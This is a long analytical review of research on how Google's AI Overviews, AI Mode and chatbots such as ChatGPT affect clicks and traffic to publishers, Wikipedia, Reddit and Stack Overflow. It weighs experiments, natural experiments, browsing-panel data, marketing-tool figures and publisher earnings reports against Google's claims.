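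Radsch concludes that users gain "nothing measurable" from overviews, which the article's headline shortens to "nothing". The survey supports "nothing measurable" better than "nothing", because participants were recalling two weeks of searches, most of which had no overview in either group. Saving 20 seconds on a question about dandelions is a real benefit, but few people would remember it two weeks later. Agarwal also told Seufert that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience.

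The satisfaction measure was sensitive enough to detect a large change, because people in the AI Mode group rated their overall satisfaction more than one point lower than those on ordinary Google. Overviews therefore probably bring no large benefit that people notice and remember. Agarwal's explanation is that people read the overview because it is in front of them, and are just as content to open a link when it isn't.

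### The AI Mode group

People in the third group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 on ordinary Google, according to the June revision. This suggests that AI Mode takes more visits from publishers than AI Overviews do, but this comparison provides much weaker evidence than the main one.

Far more people left this group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a different one that made Google show a plain list of links. Those who remained were probably more willing than average to accept a generated answer, so random assignment no longer guaranteed that the groups were alike. There might have been more clicks if the people who most wanted links had stayed.

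However, the researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, even if it contained several questions, so clicks per question were even lower than 0.36. For example, a person who asked five questions and clicked once would count as making one click per search.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who could use only AI Mode had a click-through rate 18.8 percentage points lower. Lazuk adds that their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points, so some of the clicks Google lost may have moved to Bing or DuckDuckGo. The experiment also sent every search to AI Mode, including searches by people trying to reach a website they already knew. Ordinary users can choose when to use AI Mode, and they may choose it for questions that would have produced few clicks anyway.

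### How far the results extend, and Google's position

The participants were paid volunteers on Prolific, with an average age of about 38. If they are more comfortable with AI than other Americans, the experiment may overstate the effect, because overviews seemed to reduce clicks more among such people. The experiment may understate the effect if the participants are younger than other searchers. Neither pattern is firm enough to justify adjusting the 38% estimate.

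The lack of data on phones is a more serious gap. Radsch expects larger losses on phones, and an overview fills more of a small screen. But people may use their phones for different questions, such as finding a nearby shop, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

Two weeks is also a short time for habits to change. Sen suggested to Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would reduce the loss, or switch to AI Mode, which would increase it. Since January 2026, Google has also made its overviews longer, which could prevent more clicks, and in October it introduced more prominent links, which could bring some back.

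Publishers would probably recover less traffic than the experiment suggests if Google dropped overviews for everyone. The extension hid overviews from a few hundred people and left nothing in their place. Google would probably show more featured snippets instead, which also answer some questions without a click. Some users might take their questions to ChatGPT, which sends publishers very few visits. Seufert said that people at Google had defended overviews to him by asking what else they could have done when ChatGPT threatened their business.

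Google does not appear to have responded publicly to the experiment. It disputed an earlier Pew Research Center study of clicks, which it said used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. That objection applies less to this experiment, because participants typed their own queries in their own browsers and were randomly assigned to see overviews or not. Google could still fairly object that American desktop users don't represent all of its traffic.

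In August 2025, Google said that people are happier with Search and use it more, and that the total number of organic clicks it sends to websites was "relatively stable year-over-year". The total could stay stable despite a 15% fall in clicks per search if the number of searches grew by about 18%. Publishers would then be getting fewer visits than the same number of searches would have sent them without overviews.

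Google could test this far more precisely than outside researchers can by switching overviews off for a random sample of its users and counting clicks over several months. Agarwal told Seufert that he assumed Google had already run such an experiment on millions of people.

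## Natural experiments around the launch of AI answers

Google launched AI Overviews in some countries months before others, which let researchers compare affected websites with similar ones that weren't affected. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which a change isn't assigned at random but reaches some groups and not others for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. These studies can follow whole websites for a year or more, on phones as well as computers. Their weakness is that the groups may differ in other ways too.

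Results vary widely by site. Visits from search engines to English Wikipedia fell by about 5% after AI overviews launched, while commenting on Reddit seems to have increased. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lost about a quarter of its activity within six months of ChatGPT's release, before overviews existed.

### Wikipedia before and after AI Overviews

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with German and French articles on the same subjects. They tracked visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. Google launched Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but had not yet introduced them in Germany or France.

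Comparing English articles before and after the launch would not be enough, because visits to the German ones were falling as well. Difference-in-differences is a method that uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened anyway. It needs only four numbers, which here are average monthly visits per article:

| Articles | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | down 15.7% |
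| German | 624 | 557 | down 10.7% |

If visits to English articles had declined at the German rate, each article would have had about 3,769 visits. They had 3,559 each, or 5.6% fewer. That shortfall of about 210 visits per article comes to roughly 100 million visits a month across the sample. The full statistical model in the paper's version of 27 October 2026 gives a shortfall of 5.45% relative to German articles and 4.82% relative to French ones.

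The method assumes that without overviews, traffic to English and German articles would have changed by the same percentage, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to do so without overviews. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than German speakers during 2024, ChatGPT would account for some of the 5% decline. The American election that November may have had the opposite effect by bringing extra readers to English articles.

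### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

Earlier versions of the paper estimated the fall at about 15%, a figure that other papers still cite. The May 2026 version used different data, which ended in August 2024. It compared 52,262 popular English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese counterparts and counted all page views, not only those from search.

However, the estimate probably changed mainly because the May version compared the number of views that each group lost, whereas the October estimates match a comparison of percentages. The two methods give different results because English articles have far more readers. In the table above, English articles lost 663 visits and German ones lost 67. The difference is 596 visits, or 14% of the English starting figure of 4,222, which is close to the old estimate. But the German loss was a 10.7% decline, and the same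 percentage decline in English articles would be 453 visits. Subtracting 453 from 663 leaves the 210 visits that the October estimate implies.

The May data give a similar result when analyzed the same way. Average daily views fell by 16.6% in English and by about 13.5% in the other four languages combined. One of that version's checks, a model of percentage changes, found that overviews reduced views by only 3.5%. Another, which gave popular articles more weight, found a reduction of 8.1%.

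Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan defended the original approach by arguing that a publisher's income depends on total views. That is a good reason to report the loss in views, but the loss still has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. A general decline in reading normally takes more views from a popular page than from an obscure one, so an estimate of about 5% is much more credible than 15%. The May version also reported a larger effect on culture articles (19.6%) than on science and technology articles (7.4%), but it calculated these figures in the same way, so they are probably too high too.

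### Reconciling 5% with the experiment's 38%

A 5% fall in Wikipedia's search visits can be consistent with the randomised experiment, in which people made 38% fewer organic clicks, because the experiment's figure covers only searches that triggered an overview. Most searches that led to English Wikipedia in 2024 did not trigger one.

As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose search engines would have sent English Wikipedia 1,000 visits without overviews. About 40% of its readers are in the United States, so about 400 of those visits would come from there. Google handles about 90% of searches, which leaves 360. If 18% of those searches showed an overview, overviews could have affected about 65 visits. A 38% loss would remove about 25 of them, or 2.5% of the 1,000.

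That is about half the measured fall. The 18% comes from 2025 audits, and overviews may have been rarer in 2024, which would widen the gap. But people often reach Wikipedia by asking factual questions, which trigger overviews unusually often. The calculation would give 5.45% if about 40% of the relevant searches had an overview, which seems high for 2024. Overviews also reached Britain and India in August and more than 100 countries in October, so by the end of the study they affected many readers outside the United States. An overview may also replace an encyclopedia article more completely than it does the average page.

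The two results are therefore compatible, though the inputs are too rough for one to confirm the other. The same calculation suggests that Wikipedia's loss has grown. If overviews now reach all its readers and appear on 42% of their searches, as in the 2026 experiment, the loss would be about 14%.

### Reddit, where commenting increased

Google doesn't let AI Overviews draw on sexually explicit pages, although its ordinary results can still list them. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used this rule to divide Reddit into 70,683 general communities, which overviews can cite, and 34,329 adult ones, which they can't. They compared activity before and after 15 August 2024, when Google extended overviews from the United States to six more countries. They tracked activity until July 2025.

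Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in the general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult ones. The gap grew by 12.6 comments, or 12.0% of the general communities' starting level. On the same measure, the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The decline in adult communities accounts for 3.5 of those 12.6 comments. That part can be credited to overviews only if the general communities would have lost as many comments without them.

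Smaller communities gained proportionally more. Comments rose by 56% in communities with 239 to 2,080 subscribers, and by 10% in the largest quarter of communities. Overviews may have led people to communities they wouldn't have found in ordinary results.

Zhang and colleagues explain the increase by distinguishing factual content from content based on experience. Someone who wants the capital of France can get it from the overview without visiting a site, but someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may see that the overview comes from a discussion and open that discussion to read the rest. The researchers had a language model sort the communities into these two kinds and found that the effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in those based on experience.

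This only partly fits the contrast with Wikipedia. If summaries mainly replace factual content, Reddit's factual communities should have lost activity, but they gained 7.7 comments a day. The studies also measure different things. Commenters are a small and unusually committed part of any site's audience, so Reddit could gain commenters while losing visitors who only read.

Overviews also may not have caused the whole increase. The number of commenters in the general communities fell relative to the adult ones between January and April 2024, then rose relative to them after overviews launched in the United States in May. Zhang and colleagues interpret the later rise as an early effect of overviews, which would mean their estimate is too low. The earlier fall was in the opposite direction to the increase they found, but it shows that the two groups don't always move together. In another of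 their checks, the result for comments stops being statistically significant if the two groups drifted apart after August by more than 30% of the largest such drift beforehand, which is a fairly low threshold.

Google's ordinary results may also have sent Reddit more visitors during this period. The paper tests for sudden changes within 30 days of three events, including Google's content deal with Reddit and its March 2024 ranking update, and finds no increase in comments. That test could miss the effect of a gradual change in ranking. The American election probably also produced more discussion in general communities than in adult ones.

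The gains shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. They fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than five in communities based on experience, and from 7.7 to 4.8 in factual communities. AI Mode plausibly caused this drop, since people can ask it a follow-up question instead of opening the discussion. But it had been open to everyone in the United States since May, and the gains held steady through July. Either few Americans used it at first, or something else contributed to the drop.

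### People who start using a chatbot

Chatbots can reduce visits to websites even if Google's results page stays the same, because people who ask ChatGPT may search less. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,041 Americans who began using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. It compared early adopters with people who started later, counting someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks of use.

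Searches on conventional engines changed little at first but were more than 20% lower from about 20 weeks after adoption. People made fewer informational searches but just as many searches for a single brand name, which they usually make to find a particular website. Chatbots at the time had almost no access to current web pages and gave no links, so they were little use for reaching a site.

Smaller websites lost visits, including visits from search, while the most popular ones did not. Small sites may depend more on search, whereas people already know the addresses of large ones. Education sites also lost visits. Adopters saw fewer display advertisements, so some publishers probably lost money. Visits to news sites didn't fall, which is unsurprising because chatbots couldn't report the news at the time. We can't infer much from this about the effect of chatbots that can report the news.

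Shi and colleagues, whose data are about two years newer, found a larger drop in searching. Households searched slightly more when they first adopted ChatGPT, but about 39% less by weeks 20 to 30. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also found that households that adopted ChatGPT spent less of their browsing time on search sites. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), however, found a short-lived rise in searching and visits to a wider range of websites. In Shi and colleagues' data, searching rose briefly before falling, which may explain why studies that cover different periods disagree.

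People choose when to adopt a chatbot, which is a problem for all these comparisons. A student might start using ChatGPT for a long essay, search heavily that month, and search less once the essay is finished. Comparing the student with someone who adopts later doesn't remove that pattern, because the later adopter may not have an essay to write yet.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025, which allowed a better test. Shi and colleagues compared households that already used ChatGPT without an account with households that used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but they detected no overall change in conventional searching. Households that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. The estimate for heavier searchers was positive but too imprecise to show whether they searched more.

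The effect of adding web search to ChatGPT was therefore much less obvious than the 39% decline. Much of the decline may come from tasks that need no web search, such as explaining a formula, or from changes in people's lives around the time they adopted ChatGPT. Both studies also cover only desktop browsing, so they miss searches people moved to their phones.

### Lost readers and lost contributors

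A site whose users write its content can lose readers, contributors or both. On Stack Overflow, they are often the same people. A programmer who asks ChatGPT about an error message doesn't visit the site or post a question that someone might have answered and thousands of others might later have read.

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Reddit's developer communities between October 2021 and March 2023. After ChatGPT's release, visits and new questions fell on Stack Overflow, but activity in the Reddit communities showed no sign of decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected Reddit. People may go there partly for the company of other developers, which they don't get from a chatbot.

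Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), whose study Zhang and colleagues summarise, estimated that Stack Overflow activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced and inexperienced users reduced their posting by similar amounts, and other users' ratings of the posts did not change significantly, so the site lost more than dispensable beginners' questions. In 2026, TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival* reported research finding that some of the best contributors had left because they felt their effort went unrewarded.

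Fewer answers make a site less useful, which gives people another reason not to visit, and AI companies also lose training material. In Communications of the ACM, Burtch's team warned of this "vicious cycle". They also found that the damage depends on the topic, and that ChatGPT does best where it has plenty of training data. A programmer with a question about a new or obscure tool may still need a person to answer it.

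Most Wikipedia readers never edit, so the site could lose many visits without soon losing many contributors. Early evidence on its readers is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared six language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it wasn't. Visits rose in both groups, though generally by less where ChatGPT was available, and neither reading nor editing dropped significantly. Padilla and colleagues also found no significant effect on adopters' visits to Wikipedia.

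Averages like these can hide losses on particular articles. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, to write encyclopedia articles from the titles of 2,206 recent, popular Wikipedia pages. It measured how closely each result matched the real page and compared the half that matched best with the rest. After ChatGPT launched, monthly views of the closely matched articles during their first six months fell by about 29,000 per article relative to the others. Monthly edits also fell by about seven per article relative to the others, but this result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

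ChatGPT may not have caused the loss of those views. Views of the closely matched articles hardly changed, and the gap came mostly from growth in the poorly matched ones. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the model could not describe later events well. The poorly matched articles may therefore have included more pages on major news stories, which would have attracted readers with or without ChatGPT.

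Even if editing has held up so far, it may decline later as a result of lost readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research on Chinese Wikipedia, which found that people contributed less when the site's audience shrank. A year or two of data after ChatGPT's release may be too little to detect a delayed decline. Economic models of content supply cover the longer term.

### Why evidence from Google News may not carry over

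Publishers had a similar dispute with Google over news aggregators, which collect headlines and short extracts from many sites. Most studies found that aggregators brought publishers readers. Zhang and colleagues cite Athey, Mobius and Pál (2021), who found that news consumption fell by roughly 20% after Google News closed in Spain in December 2014. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found that visits to other publishers fell during a period when Associated Press stories disappeared from Google News, apparently because readers of those stories had been looking for more coverage elsewhere.

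In October 2014, Google News in Germany began requiring publishers' permission to show extracts. Calzada and Gil (2020) found smaller effects there, with losses mainly among outlets that opted out. Padilla and colleagues note that aggregators seem to have helped less-visited outlets most. Overviews may similarly have helped small communities on Reddit.

AI Overviews can answer a searcher's question more fully than aggregators do. A headline and a sentence about an earthquake give people a reason to open the article, while an overview that explains how to remove dandelions may leave nothing more to look up. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan similarly note that an overview can satisfy a query before the searcher reaches the ordinary links.

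Going without an AI Overview also differs from losing Google News. When Google News closed in Spain, readers lost a page of links to stories they might not have known to look for. Someone who doesn't see an AI Overview has already decided what to look for and still has a page of search results. An overview can therefore add readers in the way Google News did mainly by citing sites the searcher wouldn't have found in those results. Overviews cite many such sites, but people seldom click the citations.

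## Click records from browsing panels, keyword tools and publishers

Most of the numbers people quote about AI Overviews come from click records, not experiments. Researchers have followed a panel of Americans as they browsed, marketing companies have tracked clicks on large sets of search terms, and publishers have reported their own losses. Some of these records cover phones, and together they cover far more searches than the randomised experiment did.

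Reported losses vary from about 10% to 89%, mainly because the figures measure different things. Some cover a single link on one kind of search, and others cover all the visits a company gets from Google.

### Pew's browsing panel

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Panel members install a tracking app on at least one phone, tablet or computer. The polling company Ipsos recruits them from a list of postal addresses that covers up to 98% of the population, according to Pew's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*. They should therefore resemble the country better than the experiment's paid volunteers on desktop computers did.

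The panel made 68,879 distinct Google searches, and 18% of them produced an overview.

| What people did after seeing the results page | With an overview | Without an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, about two-thirds of the total, people went to another Google page or to a site that the results page didn't link to.

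Full questions bring up more overviews, and people who type them may click less anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tested whether this explains the gap. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a click (the chance that someone clicks divided by the chance that they don't). The model accounts for the query's length, whether it starts with a question word, and whether it has both a noun and a verb. It also gives each panelist a separate baseline, because some people click much more than others.

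The gap remained. For the shortest and plainest queries, the odds of a click were about half as high when there was an overview. The gap narrows as queries get longer, however. The model's coefficients imply these click rates for a typical panelist:

| Query | Without an overview | With an overview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words, not a question, no verb | 6.0% | 3.3% | 44% lower |
| Ten words, a question with a noun and a verb | 5.1% | 4.0% | 20% lower |

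The rates are lower than 8% and 15% because a few people who click a lot raise the panel's average. The 20% is imprecise, since only the narrowing of the gap on longer searches is clearly statistically significant. Overviews appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words and 8% of those with one or two, so the gap is probably smaller on the queries where overviews are most common. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Their model adjusts for how a person worded a search but can't adjust for what they wanted from it.

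The study's main weakness is that Pew never saw the results pages its panelists saw. It had a web-scraping service repeat the searches in April, so the page for a search made on 1 March could have been collected more than five weeks later. Some searches that Pew labelled as having an overview would have had none when the panelist searched, and some labelled as having none would have had one. If these errors were random, they mixed the two groups and made the gap between them look smaller than it was.

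The delay also affected the click count. Pew recorded a click when the next address a person visited matched a link on the April copy of the page. If that link had disappeared by April, a real click would have counted as leaving Google for an unrelated site. This may be why Pew's click rates are so low. In the randomised experiment, 46% of searches led to an organic click when the extension hid the overview and 28% when it didn't, about three times Pew's rates. The relative falls are much closer, at 39% in the experiment and 47% in Pew's data. Google's complaint of a "flawed methodology" is therefore somewhat justified for Pew's click rates, but much less so for the relative fall.

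The other two figures are also rough. Pew collected only the first three citations in each overview, so it missed clicks on any others. But if a cited link also appeared in the ordinary results, Pew credited all clicks on it to the overview. It counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, which could happen if they glanced at a text message.

### How Ahrefs arrived at 58%

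Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, estimated that overviews reduce the click-through rate of the top-ranked page by 58% (Law, 2026, *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*). It chose 150,000 search terms that triggered an overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational ones that didn't. It used data from Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, to compare their desktop click-through rates with those of December 2023, before overviews launched.

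| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | down 78% |
| Without an overview | 7.6% | 3.9% | down 49% |

This is the same difference-in-differences method that researchers used on Wikipedia. If the first group's rate had fallen by the same percentage as the second's, it would have been about 3.7% in December 2025. The actual rate of 1.6% is 58% lower.

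For the same number of showings, 100 clicks to a top-ranking page in 2023 would have fallen to 51 without overviews and fell to 22 with them. Overviews therefore account for about 30 of the lost clicks and other changes for 49, so Law's claim that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks such a page could once earn doesn't follow. Law suggests that other features on the results page, such as maps and featured snippets, caused the wider decline. People moving to ChatGPT would not directly explain it, because a search not made on Google adds neither a showing nor a click.

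Overviews reduced clicks on the first result by an estimated 58%, but the headline of Ahrefs' press release *New Research* presents this as the loss for websites overall. The estimated loss was 51% for the second result, 33% for the fifth and 19% for the tenth, so the average for the whole page must be below 58%. In the randomised experiment, the first result lost about 48% of its clicks when the overview was at the top, and total organic clicks on affected searches fell by 38%.

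Ahrefs' estimate is somewhat higher than the experimental one and probably overstates the effect. Google may choose to show overviews for questions that can be answered in a few sentences, and those questions might have lost more clicks even without overviews. Search Console figures can also include citations in overviews, which would lower the average rate.

An earlier Ahrefs study, from April 2025, put the loss at 34.5%. It compared two dates a year apart, while the new one covers two years because overviews had already launched by December 2024. Overviews may well have become better at replacing clicks, but the two groups of search terms also had more time to diverge for other reasons.

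### The partial recovery in early 2026

Click-through rates rose again soon after the month that Ahrefs measured. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), published in April, followed 5.47 million queries for 53 brands that work with the marketing agency. These are the brands' organic click-through rates:

| Month | Queries with an overview | Queries without an overview |
|---|---|---|
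| January 2025 | 3.19% | 2.75% |
| June 2025 | 2.06% | 3.07% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

Part of the recovery was general, since the rate for queries without an overview also rose by about a fifth after December. But the rate for queries with an overview rose more, from 59% below the others in December to 38% below in February. Seer had predicted further decline, and it acknowledges that the rise could be seasonal.

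The randomised experiment ran in January and February 2026, so overviews were still reducing clicks substantially during the recovery. The two sources' 38% figures match partly by chance, because Seer compares different queries and counts only clicks to the brands it follows.

The early months in the table are harder to interpret because Seer labelled each query once, from its latest results page, and applied that label to every month. Many queries in the first column probably had no overview in January 2025, which may be why they got more clicks than the rest that month. Seer's earlier reports are not comparable with the new one because they covered only informational queries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) notes that an earlier report gave a rate of 0.57% for July 2025, while the new one gives 1.8%. Comparing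 the earlier July figure with the new February one would therefore greatly overstate the recovery.

### Why cited pages get more clicks

Seer also found that brands got more organic clicks when the overview cited them. On informational queries, brands got about 20,700 clicks per million showings when cited and 9,400 when not. Queries without an overview brought 33,500. Seer describes the difference between cited and uncited brands as 120% more clicks for being cited, and recommends that companies work to earn citations.

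Most of that advantage depends on one company. Its account supplied 47% of the showings in the uncited group and had a click-through rate of 0.20%. Without it, the group's rate rises from 0.94% to about 1.61%, and the cited brands' advantage shrinks to about 29%.

Even the 29% may not come from the citations. Google is more likely to cite well-known, authoritative sites, and people are more likely to click them anyway. If the gardening site ranks first for dandelions and readers recognise its name, it could get both a citation and extra clicks without the citation causing the clicks. Seer acknowledges that it "cannot claim causation" for this reason.

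Its monthly figures give another reason for doubt. Between September and October 2025, showings in the cited group rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million, while clicks rose only slightly, from 398,798 to 400,271. At September's click rate, the extra showings would have brought about 436,000 more clicks. Seer doesn't know whether the brands had earned more citations or Google had changed how it chose sources.

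### What publishers report

Publishers can count visits directly instead of inferring them from browsing records. The best-known survey comes from Digital Content Next (DCN), an American trade association. Kint (2025), in *Facts*, reported that Google Search referrals to DCN members were down by a median of 10% over eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median fall was 7% for news companies and 14% for others.

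*UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025) makes clear that the 10% fall in referrals compares an eight-week period with the same period a year earlier. Some accounts wrongly imply that referrals fell by 10% within the eight weeks. The survey was small, covering 12 news companies and seven others, according to Digiday. A fair number of results were positive, though declines outnumbered gains by two to one.

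More recent losses are larger. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, said its organic Google referrals fell by about 37% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). They had fallen by about 23% a year earlier, so the company lost roughly half of its Google referrals in two years. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts that "we're not planning on a search recovery".

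Shah also said that Ziff Davis content had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times the number of clicks the company got from Google Search. Most people who see a link on any results page don't click it, so those appearances don't represent 2.7 billion lost visits. They probably brought few visits. Pew's data and the experiment suggest that 100 overviews produce one to three clicks on citations. If each overview had three citations that shared those clicks equally, 2.7 billion appearances would bring roughly 9 to 27 million visits, compared with about 270 million clicks from Google Search as a whole. The click rate in AI Mode may be higher.

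| Company or group | Measure | Period | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 DCN members | Median referrals from Google Search | May and June 2025 | down 10% |
| Ziff Davis | Organic Google referrals | Third quarter of 2026 | down about 37% |
| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly unique visitors, from all sources | Third quarter of 2026 | down 14% |

Some companies instead give Google's share of their traffic, which is easy to misread because it also depends on how much traffic comes from elsewhere. At People Inc., the owner of PEOPLE and Allrecipes, Google Search fell from 54% to 24% of all traffic, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Visits from Google would have fallen by 56% if the company's total traffic had stayed the same, or by 73% if its other traffic had. A year later, the company reported a 26% fall in visits to its core websites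 (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). Its digital advertising income fell by 8%, so income doesn't necessarily fall as much as visits.

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, reported the largest drop, with click-through rates up to 89% lower when an AI overview appears. That is the maximum for particular searches, not the average for the site. If searches with an 89% loss had supplied 5% of a newspaper's Google visits, the newspaper would lose about 4.5% of its total Google visits.

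### Counts across many websites

Data from large networks depend less on one company's circumstances. Google Search referrals to publishers in a Reuters Institute report fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to Press Gazette. The report found that publishers of weather forecasts, TV guides, horoscopes and lifestyle articles were more likely to have lost traffic, and linked this to overviews. That fits the experiment, in which only informational searches measurably lost clicks.

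However, Overviews can't directly explain everything in those data, because visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching, fell by 21% over the same period.

Broader counts show smaller losses. Similarweb estimated that worldwide search traffic fell 15% in the year to July 2025, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). PPC Land reports that 69% of publishers on Index Exchange, an online ad marketplace, had fewer opportunities to show ads in 2025 than in 2024, and that the average decline was 14%.

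The longest comparison, by the audience research company SparkToro, found that visits to the top million websites fell by 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, while the number of internet users grew by 24%. Visits per user therefore fell by 29.2%. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) lists apps, unusually heavy browsing during the pandemic and a revised count of internet users as possible explanations besides AI. The comparison also starts well before AI overviews existed.

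### Google's case

Google's main argument is about total clicks, which Reid called "relatively stable" in an August 2025 post. Reid also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before, meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly return to Google.

Reid attributed this to people searching more, asking longer questions and seeing more links on each page. Reid conceded that someone who asks when the next full moon is may read the answer and stop there, but argued that people still click when they want to explore a subject or buy something. Reid also dismissed outside reports of dramatic losses as often based on poor methods, isolated examples or changes that came before AI features.

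These objections apply to some of the evidence, including DMG Media's maximum, which is an isolated example, and SparkToro's comparison, which begins before overviews were introduced. They don't apply to the randomised experiment, which Agarwal and Sen published eight months later.

Google gave no figures for total clicks. Even with those figures, a comparison with the previous year would miss some of the effect of overviews, because both years included them. As Search Engine Roundtable pointed out, overviews had launched in the United States more than a year earlier. The claim about quality has the same limitation, since a rise in longer visits since 2024 could come from better ranking. The experiment found no sign that overviews cause such a rise.

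In July 2026, Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said that AI features in Search alone were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week. According to PPC Land, several people replied that the figure meant little without a denominator. Two billion clicks a week would be less than one for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews every month. The figure also includes clicks that people would have made on ordinary links if there had been no AI answer, so we can't tell from it whether websites gained or lost traffic.

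Google has not published total clicks by year, country or type of site, but it has released some narrower data. It reported that people are about twice as likely to click on links from sites they have marked as preferred. It also gives some site owners their AI impressions, and British publishers are due to receive click data too. Reid again gave no figures when she repeated her argument about bounce clicks on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2026, according to TechWyse's *Google’s Liz Reid Repeats “Bounce Clicks” Argument on Bloomberg*.

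### How both sides could be right

Google's total could be stable while most publishers lose visits, because clicks may have moved between sites. Suppose Google sends 1,000 visits to a large forum and ten visits to each of 100 smaller sites. If every small site loses one visit and the forum gains 100, the total stays at 2,000. The median site loses 10% of its visits, the same as the median loss in DCN's survey.

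News sites also make up a small share of what Google links to, about 5% of the links in ordinary results in Pew's data. If they also received 5% of clicks, a 33% fall in their clicks would reduce Google's total by less than 2%, and most people would call that total relatively stable.

Reid said that this kind of shift was happening and that forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand reviews were gaining. The growth in Reddit comments after overviews launched supports this to some extent. But *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit's search referrals fell by over one million a week in October 2026, so being a forum no longer seems to guarantee more visitors from Google. Small sites may have done worst. *A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026) reports that small publishers lost 60% of their referral traffic in two years.

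The randomised experiment counted clicks to all outside websites, so a shift in clicks from some sites to others can't explain why its result differs from Google's claim. Only growth in searching could explain the difference, and Google hasn't said how much searching has grown.

The claim may also have been more accurate in August 2025 than it is now. Stacked Marketer's *Does AI hurt search traffic… or not?* cited Chartbeat data from around that time that showed steady overall search traffic, although Similarweb already estimated a 15% fall. By December 2025, Chartbeat's figures showed the 34% fall.

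### Other reasons for falling traffic

A publisher can lose visits from Google for reasons unrelated to overviews. If a ranking update moves the gardening site from first place to fifth, the site will lose many of its clicks, and its publisher may not be able to separate that loss from the effect of an overview using its own records. USA TODAY Co. attributed a 32% fall in one type of advertising income to fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner, and a Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

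Demand for news changes too. A comparison of November 2025 with November 2024 starts in the month of an American presidential election. The election probably explains only a little of the decline across Chartbeat's network, because the decline from one December to the next was just as large.

Social media affects publishers' total traffic more than their Google referrals. According to Stacked Marketer, Chartbeat's data showed that referrals from Facebook had fallen by 50% since 2019 and those from X by 65% since Elon Musk bought it. Publishers have also been losing habitual readers, who type in their addresses or search for them by name. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because the number of such readers was already falling. AI overviews don't stop anyone from going straight to a newspaper's homepage,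 so some of the decline in total visits must have other causes.

The companies that publish their traffic losses may not be typical, because publishers whose search traffic held steady have less reason to announce it. DCN wants regulators to restrict Google's use of its members' work, and USA TODAY Co. is suing Google for $901 million. A chief executive may also prefer to blame Google for a bad quarter. Ziff Davis and USA TODAY Co. reported their figures to investors, which gives them a reason to be accurate about the size of a fall, but not necessarily about its cause.

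## Audits of which sites AI answers cite

AI Overviews cite thousands of sites, most of them rarely, and roughly 5% to 11% of the claims in overviews lack support in the cited pages. These findings come from audits, in which researchers send many queries to an AI search service, save the answers and check the cited pages. No real searchers take part, so the results depend heavily on which queries the researchers choose.

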